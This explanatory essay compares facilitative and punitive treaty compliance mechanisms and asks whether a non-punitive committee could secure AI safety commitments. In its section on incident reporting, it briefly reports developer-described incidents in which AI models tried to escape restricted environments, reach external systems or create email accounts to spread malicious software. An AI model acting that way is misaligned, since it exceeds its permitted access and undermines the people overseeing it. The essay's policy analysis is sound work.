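# Facilitative and punitive compliance mechanisms in treaties, and whether a non-punitive committee could secure AI safety commitments

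## What happens when a state breaks a treaty

A treaty is a formal agreement between states that creates legal obligations for those that ratify it, called its parties. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, reported that about 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral treaties were in effect. Parties sometimes break their obligations. Many breaches are minor, such as submitting a report late, but a few governments have secretly built weapons they had renounced. The provisions of a treaty that deal with breaches are called its compliance mechanism.

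Some treaties have facilitative mechanisms, in which a committee responds to a breach with dialogue, advice, assistance or an agreed plan, without penalties. The committee that oversees the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change works this way. Other mechanisms are punitive and end in sanctions, which are penalties that the other parties impose on a state for its breach, such as suspended voting rights or trade restrictions. Scholars have long disagreed about which design gets states to keep their promises. On the managerial view, most breaches come from unclear rules, slow change or lack of capacity, so the right response is help. On the enforcement view, states are tempted to cheat on demanding commitments and keep them only if they would lose more than they gain by cheating. A mixed view holds that facilitation works best when backed by sanctions. The dispute now matters for artificial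 intelligence (AI) too, because governments and companies have begun to make safety commitments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, with few penalties for breaking them.

### Why treaties need procedures of their own

No world police force enforces treaties. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but only after it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have consented, and fewer than half of the UN's members have made a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction. Simmons notes that states rarely go to international courts, even to clarify what the law is.

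General international law instead offers self-help. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets ground rules for treaties between states, covers "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured party may suspend or terminate it. If it has more, the others may unanimously agree to suspend or terminate it, either for the offender alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, as it might under a disarmament treaty, any of them may suspend its own performance. A late report will hardly ever count as a material breach, so Article 60 is of little use against the most common failures.

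An injured state may also take countermeasures, which means temporarily not performing an obligation it owes the offender, even under an unrelated treaty, to pressure the offender to comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first call on the offender to comply and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate to the injury, must stop once the offender complies, and may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

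Both remedies suit a treaty that works as an exchange between two sides. If one state raises a tariff it had promised to keep low, the other can raise its own. They work poorly for a treaty that protects something everyone shares. A state that abandons its limits on ozone-destroying chemicals because a neighbour has exceeded them damages the ozone layer over its own population. Under a human rights treaty, retaliation in kind would harm people who were not responsible for the breach, and Article 60 rules out suspending provisions that protect the human person in humanitarian treaties. Both remedies also leave each state to judge for itself whether a breach has occurred and how serious it is, and a small state has little to withhold from a large one.

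Most treaties have no strong outside enforcer, yet many hold. The dominant explanation, according to Simmons, is that such agreements are self-enforcing. Each party complies as long as it gains more from doing so than from breaking the agreement, because a breach could lose it the other side's cooperation (reciprocity) or the trust of future partners (reputation). Simmons adds that reputation is a weaker deterrent where others cannot easily observe what a state does, or where states seldom deal with each other. A compliance committee is partly meant to address these weaknesses by collecting the facts in one place and letting the parties respond together with something milder than suspending the treaty.

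### How a compliance committee handles a case

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, has a compliance procedure that became a model for many later environmental treaties. The meeting of the parties elects ten states to its Implementation Committee for two-year terms, with regard to geographical balance, and each state sends an official. Other treaties use committees of individuals who serve in their own right, such as the nine-member committee of the Aarhus Convention, a mainly European treaty on public access to environmental information and justice. Recommendations from officials carry more weight because the officials represent governments, but they can also bring their governments' disputes into the committee.

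A case can start in several ways. A party that cannot comply despite its best efforts may report itself, since the committee can recommend help. One party may also submit a complaint about another, with evidence, though states are usually reluctant to accuse each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, cases usually start with the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. It compares each party's reported figures with that party's limits, asks for an explanation if the figures exceed them, and refers the matter to the committee if it receives no satisfactory answer within three months. Some committees may also open a case themselves, as the Paris committee does when a party has not submitted its national climate plan. Under the Aarhus Convention, members of the public may bring a case.

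The committee then needs to establish the facts, but the rules limit its sources. The Montreal committee works mainly from the party's own reports and its answers to questions, and it may gather information on the party's territory only by invitation. Its work therefore depends heavily on verification, the means by which parties check whether others keep their commitments, and self-reporting is a weak form of it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, recalls that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale-catch data to appear within the quotas of the whaling treaties, so a committee working from those reports alone would have found no breach to discuss.

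After hearing the party, the committee looks for what the Montreal rules call an "amicable solution". The party may take part in the discussion but not in drafting or adopting the recommendation. The committee often recommends a plan with dated targets and requests progress reports. Its recommendation goes to the full meeting of the parties, which makes the decision. This gives the outcome political backing, but it also gives the party's allies a chance to soften it. By contrast, under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one branch of the committee could impose consequences directly, and a party that had missed its emissions target could appeal only on the ground that it had been denied due process.

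The parties to the Montreal Protocol have agreed on a list of measures that their meeting may take, ranging from assistance to cautions to the suspension of rights under the Protocol. The range across all treaties is wider.

| Response | What happens to the party | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The committee explains the rule or suggests how to meet it | Facilitation |
| Assistance | A fund or other parties pay for equipment, training or legal drafting | Facilitation |
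| Agreed plan | The party accepts dated steps back to compliance | Facilitation (its outer limit) |
| Caution or public finding | The committee or the parties publicly identify the state as in breach | Naming |
| Suspended rights | The party loses a vote, or access to a fund or market | Sanction (sanctions begin here) |
| Deduction | The party gets a smaller allowance in the next period | Sanction |
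| Trade limits | Other parties stop trading with it in the goods concerned | Sanction |
| Referral | The case goes to a body that can impose sanctions, such as the Security Council | Sanction, once that body acts |
| Expulsion | The state loses its membership | Sanction |

Naming a state as noncompliant takes away no money or rights, so its force depends on whether anyone cares about the violation. Some evidence suggests that people do. Simmons reports survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which respondents were much more likely to oppose a policy once they learned that it violated international law, but she cautions that mass opinion does not translate easily into electoral pressure. She also describes Xinyuan Dai's theory that even a treaty body with no enforcement power can matter domestically, because its findings give voters the information they need to punish a government. This mechanism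 weakens wherever opponents of compliance dominate elections.

Help and punishment can also be hard to tell apart. If a fund stops paying a party because it is in breach, that is a sanction, even if everyone involved calls the procedure supportive. Expulsion has a different drawback, because it can release a state from its treaty obligations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and six months later the European Convention on Human Rights ceased to bind Russia.

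### Keeping the rule and solving the problem

A state complies with a rule when its behaviour matches what the rule requires. A rule is effective, in the ordinary sense, when it solves the problem that led states to write it. Researchers often cannot isolate a treaty's effect, because many other things influence whether a fish stock recovers or a river runs clean. Raustiala therefore uses a more modest test, under which a rule is effective to the extent that it leads to desired changes in behaviour.

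Even on that test, a rule can have high compliance and little effect, or low compliance and some effect. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked nearly perfect but the treaties had almost no effect on whaling. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell with output, and those states came into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties without doing anything to implement them. Most traffic exceeds speed limits, yet the limits seem to hold speeds down. In the first months after Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5%. Los Angeles had failed for decades to meet American clean-air standards when Raustiala wrote, but the number of days on which it exceeded the ozone limit had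 fallen from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999.

The gap matters more between states than within them, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, whereas a legislature can bind people who voted against a law. Governments can therefore secure an excellent compliance record by promising very little. Interpreting that record requires knowing the treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A committee that finds no breaches may be doing its job well, or it may be supervising a treaty that requires states to change nothing. Telling which is true means comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without the treaty. Occasionally a rule changes while most other things stay the same, which creates a natural experiment, but Raustiala warns that these are rare.

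### What the existing AI commitments provide for breach

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. They undertake to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference may recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. Parties that disagree about a possible breach are to negotiate or choose some other peaceful means, and the Conference may help them reach a friendly settlement. The convention has no separate compliance committee and no sanctions, which places it at the mild end of the table. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect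 their national security interests, and it largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use. Much of what worries people about frontier AI would fall under one of these exemptions.

The United States and China have less to break, because their AI arrangement only sets out purposes for talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) carried Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement on 11 November that the two countries had launched it. Its aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, are to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. If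 one side kept quiet about an incident, the other could complain through that channel or leave the talks, but the arrangement as Bessent described it includes no body that could establish what happened.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It is not a treaty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor and an independent committee of the board of directors. The accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

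The accord's sentences differ in how firmly they bind the companies. In the central passage, the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A former official of the US committee that screens foreign investments, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, objects that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has failed to honour them. The former official adds that "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards. Simmons makes the same distinction for treaties, where "must" is the language of hard law and "should" that of soft law. But the longer extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include a later sentence in which the companies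 declare that they "are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. That sentence is stronger than a recommendation but falls far short of an enforceable duty.

A company that ignores the Accord faces no stated consequences, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Companies could still face penalties under existing laws. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation of several AI companies under such laws by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator. Safety advocates reply that these laws apply only after the damage is done, The News International reports.

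The commitments have since become more precise. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December: an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. By the later date, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. An outsider could check whether a company has hired an auditor, which was hardly possible when the commitments only said "should". Unlike the Montreal procedure, however, the Accord has each company supply its own committee, and no outside body confirms or rejects the findings. Full compliance would not prove much by itself either, because many AI developers already had internal safety teams before anyone signed, as Crowell & Moring note.

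## The case for facilitation without penalties

The managerial view holds that a treaty without penalties need not be weak. Its best-known statement comes from two American lawyers, Abram Chayes of Harvard Law School and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) argues that states seldom set out to break their treaties, so threats do little about the breaches that occur. They developed the argument at length in their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995).

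### Why states might comply without threats

Chayes and Chayes openly assume that states have a general tendency to comply with treaties. Nobody can measure how often states do so. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score that record. The opposite claim, that governments break their promises whenever they benefit from doing so, is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes chose their assumption because they find it more useful for people who draft and run treaties. Anyone who thinks that states respond only to incentives will turn to military or economic sanctions and overlook the other tools. That is a sensible reason for choosing an assumption, but supporters of the managerial view cannot cite the overall compliance record as evidence.

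They also argue that officials do not have time to keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every treaty, so following the rule becomes routine, and anyone in a ministry who proposes an open violation has to argue against that routine. They add that governments can protect their interests before they sign. The first international conference on the ozone layer took place in 1977, eight years before states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. In Washington, nine other agencies and offices cleared the State Department's draft position. A treaty negotiated this way has usually addressed the main objections of the people who will carry it out.

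Governments also treat treaties as law, and they react more strongly to a breach than to other unwelcome conduct. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Chayes and Chayes suggest that a new Soviet defence system would have prompted a limited American counter-move if there had been no treaty, but would have damaged all aspects of the two countries' relations if it breached one. A sceptic can fairly reply that governments would then be complying to avoid the damage they expect from a breach, which is how the enforcement view explains compliance too.

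They also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations. He found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which there was a serious question of whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. The low number could mean that the United States takes its promises seriously, or that it rarely promises anything inconvenient.

### What goes wrong instead

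If states mostly mean to comply, their breaches need another explanation, and Chayes and Chayes point first to unclear wording. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, banned import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, lawyers in the Nixon administration devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers nominally volunteered to limit their sales. Because the United States had imposed no official quota, lawyers could argue either way about whether it had broken the treaty. More detailed wording only partly solves this problem, because precise rules create loopholes. Under President Reagan, a special legal unit in the Defense Department checked each planned test of space-based missile defences against intricate internal rules and concluded that the tests complied with the ABM Treaty. The rules were secret,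 no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted the same reasoning from the Soviet Union.

Other breaches come from a lack of capacity. Any government can stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere by deciding to, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% it has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors, technical judgment and money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Rich states have limits too, since Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably as willing and able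 as any to control such exports.

Compliance also takes time. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to make their cuts. At the extreme, the drafters of human rights treaties expected some states to need a very long time to comply. An observer who looks at a single year may therefore mistake slow progress for refusal to comply.

Each of these problems has its own remedy, and a penalty is a poor substitute for any of them. A fine does not clarify an ambiguous rule, and it leaves a government that cannot afford inspectors with even less money to hire them. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that some governments joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them. They also accept that parties reasonably demand stricter compliance where national security is at stake, and that coercion has a place in egregious cases.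 The managerial view in its original form is therefore a claim about most breaches, and it allows for punishing the exceptions.

They describe sanctions as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy", which is why states rarely use them. Their examples also suggest that sanctions can be unfair. The United States threatened Japan with trade sanctions over whaling and hinted at them over ivory. It also used its own trade law against countries it accused of breaking GATT rules, although many critics thought the law itself violated GATT. Few other countries have a market large enough to make such threats effective.

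### How reporting and argument change conduct

Without penalties, pressure has to build through reports, questions and answers. A party that is asked about a gap between what it reports and what the rule requires has to justify itself. If it says that the rule is unclear, the parties can clarify it, and if it says that it lacks money or skills, they can offer both. As these exchanges remove its excuses, a party that still has not complied must eventually either do so or openly flout its obligation. Chayes and Chayes, who call the whole process "jawboning", think even powerful states find that choice very uncomfortable. According to *The New Sovereignty*, this is because modern states get much of what they want through membership of international bodies, so they need to remain in good standing with the other members.

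Their main example is a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, but this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government maintained for years that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed, before admitting the breach and agreeing to remove it. Persistent questioning had made the Soviet explanation hard to sustain, but the United States had also tied the dispute to future arms agreements, so Moscow risked losing progress on those as well. Japan's acceptance of the 1989 ban on trading ivory is similarly mixed evidence. Besides the American hint of sanctions, the other parties to the wildlife trade convention threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. In both cases jawboning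 made the choice clear, but it is hard to know whether it would have been enough alone.

Oil tankers are a better example of improving compliance without heavier penalties. Tankers used to discharge oil into the sea along with their ballast water, and from 1954 states limited how much a ship could release on each voyage. Nobody could easily check what a captain did in mid-ocean, and tightening the limits achieved little. In 1978 the UN's shipping agency instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that the oil and water never mixed. The tanks were expensive, yet compliance came close to 100%, because an inspector can see whether a ship has them. When people keep breaking a rule, it may be better to rewrite the rule than to increase the penalty. There was still some coercion, since port authorities can detain a ship that fails an inspection.

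### Nuclear safety by peer review

The closest safety precedent for a facilitative AI agreement is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which states adopted in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Its duties are general. For example, a party must keep its nuclear regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. At least every three years, each party submits a national report on how it meets these duties. The other parties read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting. The convention has no sanctions. It also keeps the discussions confidential, which lets experts speak frankly but gives voters and journalists less evidence to use against a government that performs badly.

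In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan had been a party to the convention from the start. The country's nuclear safety agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. Later that year Japan replaced the agency with a new, independent regulator.

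Peer review had therefore failed for a decade to bring about a reform that the convention's text plainly implied. Japan then made that reform within about eighteen months of the accident. It had money and engineers, so lack of capacity does not explain the delay. Ambiguity explains some of it, since a government could argue that an agency inside a ministry was "effectively" separate. It also seems likely that the arrangement suited the people who ran it, and that polite questions from foreign experts gave them little reason to change it.

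Sanctions might not have worked better in the case of Fukushima, because the other parties would first have had to agree that Japan was in breach, and many had nuclear industries of their own to protect. One disaster also cannot show how many plants became safer because a government wanted to avoid embarrassment at the next review meeting. Still, a treaty on AI safety would depend on the same process, which did not correct a visible weakness in Japan, a cooperative and technically advanced country.

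### Reports that punishment would suppress

Another argument against penalties is that they discourage people from admitting mistakes. The standard example comes from aviation. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

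The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power over them, began to run the scheme. NASA removes the names before it shares the findings. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days and meets certain other conditions. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

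The same argument applies to AI developers, which are often the first to know that something has gone wrong. Lee (2026) notes in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that leading developers described incidents in July in which models tried to escape restricted environments, access external systems or create email accounts to spread malicious software. If a regulator fined companies for every such disclosure, they would have a reason to disclose less, and perhaps to look less carefully for problems.

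This argument applies to people and companies, but it does not transfer easily to states. The FAA's promise is valuable to a pilot because the FAA could otherwise suspend the pilot's licence. No international body has comparable power over the United States or China, so it would have little punishment to waive. A government could offer its own AI companies immunity and collect excellent reports, then decide not to share them because it might want to hide how capable its models are or how badly a military project has gone. A committee without penalties would remove the fear of punishment, but that is probably not a state's main reason for withholding information.

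### The argument applied to advanced AI

The case for a facilitative AI committee rests partly on what the leading states will accept. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to Business Today's *'Poorly managed AI poses existential risk'*. China's envoy, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation but accused "certain major Powers" of trying to preserve a technological monopoly. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) notes that Beijing also has strategic reasons to resist rules shaped elsewhere. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, sees little hope for now of a binding US–Chinese treaty on the pace of AI development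 and proposes an international body to set standards instead.

If neither power will consent to penalties, the realistic choice is between a committee that can only ask questions and no committee. This is probably the best argument for facilitation, but Kratsios's objection to new governance structures in general would also apply to a facilitative committee. The United States, China and India did not sign when twenty countries and the European Union called for AI to remain under human control, possibly with a global oversight body, according to The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Removing the penalties may not be enough to get the leading powers to join, even if it is necessary.

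The two governments have at least agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. Lee thinks such emergency measures may be the minimum common ground available. If early agreements mostly require states to report incidents and share safety practices, many failures will be late, incomplete or confusing reports, which a committee can address with common forms, training and reminders. Some states would need this help. According to The Indian Express, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Countries with no frontier developer of their own will therefore have incidents to report. The capacity argument is much less persuasive for the United States and China, which have the expertise to write good reports. A bad report from either would raise suspicions that training could not settle.

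The lack of settled technical standards is a better reason to withhold penalties, and it applies to the great powers too. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, observes that governments agree AI poses some risks but differ sharply over what they are, particularly between developed and developing countries. Even experts who agree on the danger would struggle to write an enforceable rule. One proposed red line would ban highly advanced systems that might be misaligned, meaning they might pursue goals their developers did not intend, but there is no accepted test for misalignment. A committee with the power to punish would have to invent the standard and penalise a state under it in the same decision. Without that power, it could work out what the rule means over several cases, and states would have less reason to fight every interpretation.

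The red line comes from *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024), which examines whether states should govern AI through a framework convention. This kind of treaty sets general aims and duties and creates a regular conference of the parties, who negotiate the details in later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas argue that vague shared duties could bring together states that would otherwise form rival blocs, one around the United States and its allies and another perhaps around China. Leaving the details for later could also produce better rules, because nobody yet knows how capable AI systems will become or which safeguards will work. Multilateral treaties are very hard to amend, so a detailed treaty written now might lock in mistakes for decades.

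However, their proposal goes beyond facilitation. They think AI is moving too fast for states to leave all the difficult parts until later, so they favour a hybrid, with specific duties where states already agree and vague ones elsewhere. They also want an international institution to be able to verify compliance immediately. They would make access to markets and to some of the benefits of AI depend on following the rules, and losing that access for a breach would be a sanction. Their support for starting with a framework is therefore better evidence for beginning with modest duties than for doing without penalties.

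### Easy promises and later ones

The main objection to the managerial view is that states may comply because they have promised so little. An AI agreement could achieve perfect compliance if it only required governments to report what they already publish.

Chayes and Chayes accept that compliance is only a rough substitute for solving the problem, but they reply that a vague first treaty can persuade states to join, and the parties can then tighten the rules as they gain experience and the science improves. Under the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed to do little more than cooperate on research, exchange information and harmonise their policies. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate it by that date. The Vienna Convention would have looked empty in 1986,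 but if the negotiators had insisted on a phase-out with penalties in 1985, they might well have ended up with no treaty.

However, the ozone case was unusually quick. Villalobos and Maas compared the dates when several framework conventions and their later agreements entered into force.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Vienna Convention) | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
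| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

Rules for state conduct in cyberspace have developed even more slowly. A UN expert group first met in 2004 and produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015. States have since reaffirmed them and created a permanent body to continue the work, but The Indian Express reports that the process remains non-binding. Cyberspace is arguably a closer match for AI than the ozone layer, because the leading powers are rivals there and treat it as a matter of national security.

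Framework conventions may also lead to delay. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, and that the same deadlock will slow down the protocols. Some governments may treat the convention's vague duties as the most they ever have to do, or ratify it and then refuse to join the protocols that give it force. As a partial remedy, Villalobos and Maas suggest listing in the convention the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. This would at least make stalling visible, although the parties could still fail to agree.

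In Chayes and Chayes's account, the decisive factor for ozone was the scientific consensus that formed between 1985 and 1987 about what the chemicals were doing. The managerial reply works for AI if a similar consensus forms soon enough. So far states have agreed in UN resolutions that AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which is about as specific as the Vienna Convention was in 1985.

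## The case for sanctions

The enforcement view starts from the objection that states may comply with treaties because they have promised so little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point out in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that governments choose which treaties to write and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

They illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts without also considering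 how hard the music was.

Downs and colleagues would ideally measure a treaty's depth by how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation it captures. Nobody can calculate that reliably, so they compare what the treaty requires with what states would have done without it. A researcher can estimate what states would have done from conditions on the day of signing or from the trend before it. If emissions were already falling by 3% a year, a treaty that requires a 20% cut over ten years looks fairly deep compared with emissions at signing, but it requires nothing beyond the existing trend.

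### Why deeper promises need larger penalties

The enforcement view is based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game theory model in which two states choose in each period whether to comply with a treaty or cheat. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5, but cooperation then collapses and each state gets 1 in every later period. Because cheating always brings a higher payoff in the short run, the treaty survives only if both states care enough about the future.

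Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state places on the next period compared with this one. A weight of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%. Complying forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + w/(1 − w). The state therefore does at least as well by complying if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

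Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If the payoff from cheating is 9 instead of 5, the minimum rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75. Slow detection also raises the minimum. If the other state responds only after k periods, the cheating state gets the high payoff k times, and w^k, rather than w, must reach 0.5 or 0.75.

| Payoff from cheating | Periods before the response | Lowest weight at which states comply |
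|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.94 |

Permanent collapse is the harshest response in this model, but the states could also suspend cooperation for a while and then resume it. With a weight of 0.95, one period of suspension is slightly too short to deter a state that gets 5 by cheating, but two are enough. Deterring a state that gets 9 takes four periods.

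Downs and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a trade agreement between two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100%. With a weight of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Once the cut exceeds 37.19%, even permanent punishment is not enough. That figure depends on the payoffs they assumed, but deeper commitments need stronger punishment wherever temptation grows faster than benefit.

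The penalty also has to outweigh what a state gains by cheating, which may have little to do with the harm to others. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs gives the example of a state that would save $20 million by ignoring a pollution treaty, and so needs a larger threat than one that would save $2 million. If the other parties would catch the breach only half the time, the penalty for the first state would have to exceed $40 million. But the law on countermeasures limits the response to what is proportionate to the injury, so a lawful response could still leave cheating profitable.

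Some agreements need no penalties because no party can gain by breaking them alone. Downs lists rules for bank transfers between countries, emergencies at sea and notifying others of nuclear accidents. A hotline for AI incidents needs no penalties only if governments gain nothing by hiding incidents.

### Evidence from arms, trade and the sea

Nobody can observe a government's payoffs directly, so Downs and colleagues look for two patterns the theory predicts. Treaties with weak enforcement should mostly be shallow, and treaties that become deeper should gain stronger enforcement.

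Several arms treaties fit the first prediction. The interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, froze launchers for long-range land-based missiles at roughly the number each side already had or was building, but let both sides add submarine missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40% by 1985. Each side's total nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles allowed on bombers, could grow by 50–70%. Both governments could largely comply by carrying out their existing plans.

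Later arms treaties are harder for the theory to explain. START cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and their warheads by 40%, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles. Neither provided for penalties. Downs and colleagues admit they have no easy answer. They suggest these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet political system was changing and then disappeared, which makes its earlier behaviour a poor baseline. This is fairly convincing for START, signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less so for the INF Treaty, signed four years before. There is also a risk of explaining away every deep treaty without penalties by saying that its members must have changed their minds.

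Trade is a better example of the second prediction. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once. The negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s removed many more trade barriers and made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objects. European governments likewise strengthened the European Court of Justice as they integrated their economies. In a set of environmental agreements, Downs found a correlation of 0.74 (out of a maximum of 1) between depth and the extent of enforcement. This is good evidence that states that promise more also tend to agree to stronger enforcement, but it does not show that the enforcement made them comply.

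Advocates of enforcement also dispute the claim that most breaches are accidents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain this, since a navy can measure its own ships. According to Downs and colleagues, the United States missed most of the Japanese breaches, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about.

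Their American example is weaker. Two aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000, but the United States relied on another clause that allowed up to 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. This looks more like the ambiguity Chayes and Chayes describe.

Governments saw little reason to make their own fishing fleets obey catch limits that other fleets would ignore. Compliance improved after coastal states gained control of fishing within 200 miles of their shores, which made enforcement much easier. Downs and colleagues also attribute part of the success of the 1978 oil tanker rules to enforcement, since a single day's detention in port cost a ship's operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fines. But the rules made breaches both easier to see and more expensive, so it is impossible to tell from this case which change mattered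 more.

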